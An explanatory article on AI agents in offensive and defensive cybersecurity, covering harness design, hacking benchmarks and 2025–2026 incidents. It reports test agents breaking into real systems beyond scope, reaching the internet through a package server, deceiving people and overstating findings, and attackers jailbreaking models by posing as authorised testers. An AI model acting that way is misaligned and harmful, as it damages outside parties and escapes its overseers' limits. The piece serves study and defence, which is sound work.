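# AI agents as attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and whether to call their misbehaviour "rogue"

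## What AI agents do in security work and the terms needed to judge them

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from people who have no permission to read, change or disrupt them. Much of it consists of looking for weaknesses before attackers find them and working out what happened after an attack. AI agents now do some of both. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It can search a program's code for flaws, write software that exploits them, try to break into a practice network, or sort through the records an attack leaves behind.

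Both attackers and defenders can use these skills. In July 2026 agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team then used a different language model to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 logged events, according to the news account *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

That break-in was one of several real intrusions by agents in 2025 and 2026. Criminals or spies ordered some of them. Others began during safety tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Nobody in those tests had asked for an attack on a real target. People disagree about what to call the intrusions that began in tests, and the answer depends on what instructions the agent had, what it could reach, and who had the authority to permit each action.

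### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained system that produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. Tools are the services the model can use, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The environment is the place where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. (Usage of "harness" varies. Anthropic applies it mainly to instructions and guardrails, while engineers at OpenAI apply it to the code that runs the loop.)

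*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Suppose a company asks such an agent whether any of its servers run out-of-date software. The harness puts together a prompt containing the question, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the machine. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the servers. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool request in it. One question from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the text grows too long for the model to take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

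With this design, a model has only the prompt, the tool results and its training to go on. Codex's harness describes the agent's file permissions and network access in the prompt, but separate software enforces them. If an engineer writes "no internet access" in the prompt but the network has an open path to the internet, the model is working from a false statement.

The harness also affects how capable an agent is. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites a demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 percent of a set of programming problems when it answered directly and 95.1 percent when it worked in an iterative loop. With the loop, it outperformed the newer GPT-4 answering directly. Liu concludes that evaluators should judge the model and harness as a pair. A security test score therefore applies to a particular pair, and the same model may do better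 or worse in a different harness.

### What changes when nobody approves each step

A harness can pause before every action and ask a person for permission. This works for a task of five steps, but Anthropic observes that users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests when a task needs dozens. Its Claude Code product therefore offers a mode that lets the user approve a whole plan at the start and still interrupt later. The user then judges the strategy but no longer sees each step before it happens.

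Security tests often leave the agent alone until it finishes. In the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no human sent the agent a message during the run.

Longer runs are riskier simply because they contain more actions. Suppose an agent makes a serious misjudgement in one of every thousand actions on average, and each action is independent. The chance of no such misjudgement in a run of 500 actions is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent, so roughly two runs in five would contain at least one. Real actions are not independent, which tends to make errors more harmful. Every result goes back into the prompt, so a wrong assumption from the second hour can still affect what the agent does in the ninth. Liu counts this build-up of small errors among the main risks of long-running agents, along with their tendency to keep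 going after the operator's intentions have changed.

Developers try to counter this by training agents to stop and ask, which helps only if someone is there to reply. Anthropic reports that its Claude models check in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

### Permission, scope and rules of engagement

A penetration tester attacks an organisation's systems at its request and reports the weaknesses, often using the same techniques as a criminal. Unlike the criminal, the tester has permission, normally in writing and with limits. Breaking into computers without permission is a crime in most countries.

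Suppose an online shop hires a tester, Maria, for two weeks. Her contract lists the systems she may attack: the shop's website and stock database. That list is her scope, meaning the systems and methods that a tester or agent has authority to attack or use. It excludes the shop's card payment processor, because the shop does not own that firm's systems and cannot authorise anyone to attack them. The contract also contains rules of engagement, which govern how she works. She may not trick staff into revealing passwords or take the site down during opening hours, and she must ring a named manager if she comes across real customers' data.

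On the fourth day, Maria finds a password in the stock database that would give her access to the payment firm's server. She has done her job well if she records this and stops there. Logging in would be an unsanctioned action, meaning one she has no authority to take, and quite possibly an offence, even if it takes no skill and she only wants to give her client a fuller report.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same reasoning should govern the security of AI agents. Most existing tests and filters look at the content of an action and ask whether it seems harmful. Siu and colleagues took 45 tasks from two collections of simulated attacks on agents, such as changing the recipient of a recurring payment, and one of them tried to invent an innocent situation for each. All 45 had one. (The exercise shows that innocent versions exist, and leaves open how common they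 are.) They propose four questions for every step an agent takes:

- Does the command come from someone with the authority to give it?
- Is the overall task one that the agent may pursue?
- Does this particular action serve that task?
- Does information stay within the boundaries set for it?

Maria's login would fail on the third question, since her task was legitimate and only that action fell outside it. When Hugging Face's investigators first gave their attack logs to commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker by content alone.

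A human tester knows relevant facts that the contract leaves out, but an agent may not. Maria knows that the payment firm is a real business even if nobody mentions it. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompts did not state which systems were in scope. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people. These omissions did not give the agents permission, since neither organisation could have authorised an attack on a stranger's server, but they make it harder to tell whether an agent ignored a limit or was never given one.

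### The vocabulary of security tests

Developers test the hacking skills of their models before release, partly to decide what safeguards the models need. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Human security experts train on the same exercises. Anthropic began such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The exercises deliberately prescribe no particular method. Larger versions use a cyber range, a simulated network that imitates a real organisation's.

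The agent normally works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. Sandboxes differ in what they block, and the word can suggest more isolation than there is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other machines but gave them internet access, because AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Anthropic and its testing partner mistakenly thought their environments were closed.

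Testers also tend to switch off the cyber classifier, a filter that blocks a deployed model from carrying out dangerous hacking tasks, because a low score might otherwise reflect only the filter. Switching it off leaves the model's training in place. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had no classifiers but did have their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. How a model behaves without the filter is therefore some evidence about its training, though not about the product that the public can use.

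Much of what investigators know about these runs comes from the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices to form an outside view of the Hugging Face break-in. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. The chain of thought helps such investigators because it often gives a reason for an action right beside the action. But it may leave out things that drive the model's behaviour, and a stated reason can be wrong. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that it should not have relied on Claude's statements alone to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

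Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. During reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for success, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. OpenAI describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Most cases in language models are mundane, such as finding the answers to a test on a public website. In a capture-the-flag exercise, which rewards unexpected routes, the boundary is clear only if the designers state the exercise's scope. An agent that steals the flag through a forgotten back door in the practice system may have done what the designers hoped for, but one that steals the answer key from the designers' own computer has not.

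### Misuse, misalignment and operational failure

When an agent breaks into a system that it should have left alone, there are three main kinds of explanation.

**Misuse** occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, a man with a grudge against his former employer tells an agent to break into the payroll system and copy the staff records, and the agent does so.

**Misalignment** is a model's tendency to act against its developer's or operator's intentions without anyone directing it to. For example, a company asks an agent to attack a practice copy of its payroll system and to touch nothing else. The test is set up correctly and the instruction is clear, but after failing to get into the copy, the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and uses it to enter the live system.

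**Operational failure** is harm caused by a fault in the set-up, such as an open network path, a wrong instruction or missing monitoring. For example, the same company mistakenly gives the agent the address of the live system, labelled as the practice copy, and the agent attacks the live system as instructed.

Each explanation calls for different evidence. To establish misuse, an investigator needs to know what a person wanted, and can look first at the instructions given to the agent. Operational failure usually leaves traces in configuration files and network records. Misalignment is the hardest to show because it is a tendency, and a single event may be a fluke. Investigators can learn more by rerunning the model from the same point, with the facts of its situation made clearer, than they can from the original run alone.

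One event can involve all three. Suppose a dishonest contractor sets an agent to steal a company's payroll records and orders it to leave the backup server alone, for fear of setting off an alarm. The company has left that server reachable, and when the agent gets stuck, it breaks in anyway. The contractor intended the theft, the company was careless, and the agent disobeyed the only limit the contractor had set.

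Real cases can be mixed in the same way, and first judgements about them can change. In July 2026 Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both the company's operational security and the models' alignment.

### Timeline of main events

The dates come mostly from the organisations involved. The date of Anthropic's fourth disclosure comes from a Japanese news report, TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026).

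| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anthropic reports that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations for extortion. |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude Code against about 30 organisations. |
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test (Anthropic). |
| April 2026 | The earliest of three further Claude incidents takes place (Anthropic). |
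| 26 May 2026 | An agent in an OpenAI training run gains unintended internet access (OpenAI). |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers (OpenAI). |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (OpenAI). |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible (OpenAI). |
| 25–28 July 2026 | Agents in an AISI test take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations (AISI). |
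| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses three incidents (Anthropic). |
| 4 August 2026 | AISI discloses its incident (Anthropic). |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the METR and Redwood investigators publish theirs (OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues). |
| 9 September 2026 | Anthropic discloses the January incident, its fourth (TECH+). |

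## Controlled tests of how well AI agents can attack

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in a program, use it to take control of a machine, and often move from there to another machine that holds the data. These stages take different skills, and researchers have built separate tests for them. A high score on one does not imply a high score on another, since a model that can crash a program every time may still be unable to take control of it.

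| Test | What the agent has to do | Size | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve capture-the-flag exercises | 40 tasks | Submitting the right flag |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw in real software | 1,507 flaws | The program crashes |
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 898 tasks | Getting the flag by means of that flaw |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible in attacking a browser component | 41 flaws | Up to 16 graded steps |
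| Zero Energy | Take over a simulated company network | One network | Administrator control of the research systems |

### Puzzles and crashes

Cybench, published in 2025, is easy to score because the agent either submits the right flag or does not. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that exercises of this kind use artificial flaws in fairly small programs, and that the best models already do well on many of the older tests. Models have also improved on AISI's expert-level exercises, which none had solved before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, solved 73 percent of them, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

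CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects, and the agent has to write an input that triggers each flaw. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that CyberGym counts a crash as success. A crash helps a defender confirm that a reported bug is real, but an attacker has to do much more to break in. In May 2026, they tested eight publicly available models, which reached the faulty code on nearly every bug and often crashed the program, but almost never took control of it.

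### Turning a flaw into a working attack

ExploitGym starts roughly where CyberGym stops, and takes many of its software flaws from CyberGym's collection. The agent receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an attack that lets it run its own code with privileges it should not have. The agent can reach the flag only through such an attack. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the given flaw.

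In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Wang and colleagues ran these tests with common defences switched off, such as placing data randomly in memory to make it harder for an attacker to find. When they switched the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

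The two-hour limit also lowered some scores. In a longer trial, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

An agent's score on ExploitGym also depends on whether it attempts the task, keeps trying and follows the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 its predecessor solved, partly because it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of those runs did not count because it got in through a flaw other than the one it was given. Wang and colleagues regard these 90 runs as a sign of skill, which seems correct, since a criminal would not care which flaw worked. But the instructions required the agent to use the given flaw, according to an extract of the prompt in *Brief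 notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, so in these runs the agent also failed to do what it was asked.

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to show how far an agent gets when it falls short of full control. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It measures progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line of code to running any code the attacker likes. Software checks every step, so the grading does not rely on an AI judge. For the early steps, the software records which lines of code ran and compares what happens on the faulty and repaired versions of V8. To test whether the agent can read or change protected memory, the software uses random values that the agent cannot know in advance. V8 runs with its normal defences on, but the agent receives the patch that fixed the flaw, so it knows where to look.

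In May 2026 Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 was the only public model to reach it, on one flaw and only in OpenAI's own harness. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September. According to the research group Epoch AI, the public leaderboard gives the average share of steps an agent reaches, so a perfect score on that measure means reaching every step on every flaw. Models went from struggling with ExploitBench to solving it in about four months, and it can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

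All of these flaws were already public, and software makers had fixed them. Finding new flaws is a different skill, which the security company Irregular tests with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that uses current software and devices and contains no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

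### Tasks that may have no solution

Many of ExploitGym's tasks are probably impossible, which is a serious design fault. The tasks use flaws from real software, and some of these flaws may let an attacker crash a program but do nothing else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, they later estimated by email that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. That would leave about 270 to 360 tasks with no solution, and probably more with the defences on.

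OpenAI looked into the same question after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a run of this test. It found that, across many attempts, no model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Models had therefore answered the other 700, or 78 percent, correctly at least once, which is more than the 70 percent upper limit estimated by Wang and colleagues. That estimate may be too low, or some of the correct answers may have come through a different flaw, as many did in the original experiments. A task that no model has solved may still be possible, so neither figure is an exact count of the bad tasks.

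Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17 percent of all tasks, but between 25 and 29 percent of the solvable ones if the emailed estimate is right. The fault affects comparisons between models less, because every model faces the same impossible tasks. It also matters for safety, since an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time has more reason to look for a way around the task.

One way to ensure that every task can be solved is to include only tasks that somebody has already solved. ExploitGym does this for some of its Linux flaws, which come from a competition where people had submitted working attacks. Doing it for all 898 tasks would take an enormous amount of expert work. A model might also have seen the solutions in training, which is why Wang and colleagues count the lack of published solutions as an advantage. A test could instead give credit to an agent that correctly reports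 that a flaw is not exploitable, which is often what a defender wants to know, but grading would still require knowing whether the flaw is exploitable.

AISI's July 2026 test had a related problem. In some runs, a wrong instruction led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI has since added checks that its tasks can be solved in the intended way.

### Simulated company networks

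A cyber range tests whether an agent can put many steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, which takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 attempts also got through "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. (With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.)

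AISI also tracks progress by task length, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete. The time this length took to double was getting shorter in the spring of 2026. Task length puts short puzzles and long attacks on one scale, but the estimates become less reliable as tasks get longer, because there are few 20-hour exercises to test models on and people vary in how long they take.

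These ranges had a weak route built in for the agent to find. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has no built-in route and simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, management and research. The agent starts on a machine connected to the company's network, without any network passwords, and has to gain administrator control of the research systems.

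AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of twelve successes in a row. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's results is too large to be luck.

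The agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats, including a misconfigured router that let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. However, AISI thinks the agents could have done better with an improved harness, a larger budget or human guidance.

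OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest relevant level in its safety framework. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. AISI said that the Zero Energy results support the classification. Irregular, however, concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because there is no agreed standard for how well defended a hardened system must be. Zero Energy had better security than AISI's earlier ranges, but it may still be easier to attack than the hardest targets in Irregular's collection.

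### Why testers remove safeguards and allow internet access

Almost all of these scores come from models without the classifiers that filter cyber requests. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on and an ordinary prompt. It made no progress towards an attack on any task, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped it before it had used a single tool. Testing only under those conditions would have missed that the same model could build 120 working attacks without the filters.

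Developers need the higher figure because filters can fail. Attackers write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get around safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can try more than once.

Scores measured without filters also give some indication of the cyber capabilities that will soon be available to everyone, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

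The case for giving agents internet access is similar, since a human attacker can look things up and download tools. AISI judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, but now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. After agents used the access to act against real people in July 2026, AISI paused its most dangerous tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which were in place before most testing resumed around the start of October. Internet access used to be the default, but testers must now justify it for each evaluation.

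Removing filters is easier to justify than allowing open internet access, because testers have no other way to learn what a model can do without its filters. A local copy of the necessary tools and documents provides many of the benefits of internet access, though it makes the test somewhat less realistic. The local copy also needs to be set up carefully, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the server that supplied their software packages.

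### Live defenders and the agent's own choices

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching them. In a real company, someone may notice an intruder, disconnect a machine and change the passwords, so an agent that needs 15 hours for an attack might not get that long.

How much this matters depends on the defenders. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by a human team from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The team got into both. The water facility quickly detected and blocked the intrusion, while the government organisation received security alerts and failed to act on them. A success rate against an undefended range therefore cannot give even a rough estimate of the success rate against real organisations unless we know how many of them respond like the water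 facility.

Irregular's results give one reason to think that defenders still have an advantage here. In its shorter exercises on evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in the other two categories, attacks on networks and the discovery and use of flaws. If the evasion exercises fairly measure staying hidden, GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but no better at avoiding notice. One company's exercises are weak evidence for this, and a test of an agent against a competent, alert security team would be much more informative.

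Skill tests also reveal little about what an agent will choose to do. Testers tell the agent to attack, so an agent that attacks successfully is usually following instructions. If two models with the same score each found a password for a system outside their scope, one might stop and the other might log in. To find out what an agent would do, testers have to state the scope clearly, leave a harmless way to exceed it, and count how often the agent does so.

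## Threat reports on people who direct AI agents to attack

Apart from tests, most evidence about how people use agents to attack comes from threat reports, in which security staff describe an attack or a group of attackers they have investigated. A person started each of these attacks, so the questions are how much the agent then did without help and how anyone could tell.

News stories call many of the attacks "autonomous", but they use the word for very different arrangements. Every intrusion involves deciding whom to attack, when to go from looking around to breaking in, which stolen passwords to use, what data to take and when to stop. A criminal may make all of these decisions and have the agent carry them out, make only the first, or leave even the choice of victim to the agent. An agent can issue 95 percent of the commands in an attack and still need a person's approval at every important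 point, so its share of the work doesn't show how many of the decisions it makes.

Some so-called AI attacks use AI tools as infrastructure, but no model chooses what happens next. Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, gives the example of self-copying programs that have spread since 2025 through npm, a public library of software packages.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

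In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded.

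The operators had built a harness in which Claude split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to other instances of Claude. The hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source penetration testing programs, and the operators wrote the software that connected them. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators lied, claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. Claude had only their word that they were authorized to order the work, and each job looked innocent by itself.

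Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach more machines, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, building an attack and getting in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and a person's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

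Measured by time, the human share in these two examples was between 1 and 14 percent, but the person decided in those few minutes whether the break-in went ahead. It is also unclear what the 80 to 90 percent measures, because Anthropic says only that it analysed the pace, volume and pattern of activity. The pace reached several requests per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Anthropic argues that this proves the model was working autonomously, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast, so speed alone cannot show what was making the decisions. Anthropic could read the prompts and Claude's responses, which are much better evidence, but it published none of them.

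People intervened only four to six times in the entire campaign, according to a summary of hearing testimony by SANS, an organisation that trains security staff. This is hard to reconcile with approvals at several stages for 30 targets, unless most of the attacks failed early. However, Anthropic sometimes uses "campaign" to mean the attack on a single target. If the figure is per target, people could have made more than 100 decisions in total.

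Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The checking and the worthless results also complicate the estimate of how much of the work Claude did.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported a criminal's use of Claude Code for extortion, and it says people directed that operation much more closely. The espionage campaign was therefore a real change in how much attackers delegated. But Jim Gumbley, an information security officer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, called it "a tooling improvement" that does not make security teams obsolete. Anthropic's account fits that description, because the attackers used known tools and most of the intrusions apparently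 failed.

### Why critics wanted technical indicators

Critics of Anthropic's 13-page espionage report complained that it contained few indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of files, that other security teams can look for in their own records. The report lists none, and it does not name the victims or give the evidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

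Some outsiders may still have been able to check Anthropic's account, because the company says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations. Publishing fingerprints of common open-source tools would have helped little, since many honest testers use the same tools. But a list of the attackers' network addresses would have let other organisations check whether they had been targeted. Without it, the public has to rely on Anthropic's word for nearly everything about the campaign.

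Indicators helped connect two investigations in a later case in Mexico. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government agencies, according to Live Science's account of research by the company Gambit Security. The group took records on 195 million identities. The security company Trend Micro was separately using leaked conversations with an AI agent to track a group that had broken into six Mexican government bodies around the new year. When a detailed report with indicators appeared, Trend Micro was able to confirm that the two groups were the same.

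Gambit's estimate of the agent's share is also easier to interpret than Anthropic's, because it is a share of commands, which can be counted. Claude ran about 75 percent of the commands on the victims' machines, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The figure doesn't show which commands mattered or who decided on them. The Mexican authorities had not publicly confirmed the attack when Gambit's technical report came out in April.

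### The theft of government records in Taiwan

In early July 2026 attackers used AI agents against the Taiwanese government for about four days. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream, an Israeli security company, learned of the operation when it found the attackers' working files in an online archive. The archive held nearly 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the files document 12 waves of attack with up to eight agents running at once. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for similar weaknesses.

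The attackers built their system from two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw. When the models refused some steps, the attackers described the work as authorised penetration testing, essentially the same lie that Claude had accepted in 2025. The agents exploited only known kinds of weakness, mostly weak passwords and services that should have been closed.

Dream was impressed by how the agents adapted. Between waves, they searched public security research for methods suited to the systems they were attacking, and used them in the next wave. They also checked their own results and threw out seven false findings, including an apparent flaw that was really a mail server responding too slowly. People had to do this checking in the 2025 campaign, so the attackers in Taiwan seem to have automated some of it. But the files only identify mistakes that the agents caught, and the agents may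 have missed others.

People who examined the attack disagree about how autonomous it was:

- Dream's own post calls the attack "near-autonomous" and says that getting such a system to work took careful adjustment by people.
- A Tom's Hardware article of August 2026, which relies on the Financial Times, has Dream's researchers describing it as autonomous from end to end.
- Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, according to the CNN story *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).
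- Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs calls it a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents.

"Near-autonomous" is probably a fair description of the part of the operation recorded in Dream's archive, and "hybrid" is probably fair for the operation as a whole. Dream could see the attackers' files and the ministry could investigate its own networks, but neither could watch the operators at work, so a person could have done things by hand that never appeared in the archive. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that people appear to have chosen the first targets and the objectives.

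The evidence that the attack happened is stronger than the evidence for the espionage campaign, because the victim confirmed the attack. Dream did not name the government, but someone familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. The ministry then said that its monitoring units had noticed unusual activity in July and that it had issued warnings from 20 July. It also said that the attack came from overseas and that the affected agencies had "handled" it, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The counts of accounts and records come from Dream.

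Neither Dream nor the ministry has said who was responsible. The attackers' internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while their material about the target was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. This suggests the operator reads Chinese, but it is weak evidence that a government ordered the attack.

### Operators who gave more or less direction

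Several other cases from 2026 came to light because an attacker, or an attacker's agent, left a server open to the internet. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one in which the agent had unusual freedom. The operator, a Chinese speaker, sent it a single instruction through the messaging service Telegram and then left it alone. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the agent compared how serious various flaws were with how widely people used the affected products, and chose a new target itself. The agent also started a file server that exposed the operator's files, which revealed the campaign.

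An operator from Silent Lynx, a spying group with suspected links to Kazakhstan, stayed in closer contact with the agent. The operator also used Telegram, and could send instructions from a phone while the agent worked against Central Asian governments. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of the intrusion. The operator had approved certain potentially destructive commands in advance. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* that CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, pieced this together from more than a dozen gigabytes of files on an exposed server. Like the operator in the Unit 42 case, this one used the Hermes harness with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

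Delegation also lets one person attack more targets. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Google reported in September that a criminal had used a group of agents to steal thousands of login details in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). At that speed, software must have done most of the work, but the criminal may still have chosen every target.

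### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's now-defunct cost-cutting office, founded the startup. The agents took less than twelve hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relies on a Washington Post story about Cathedral's report. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

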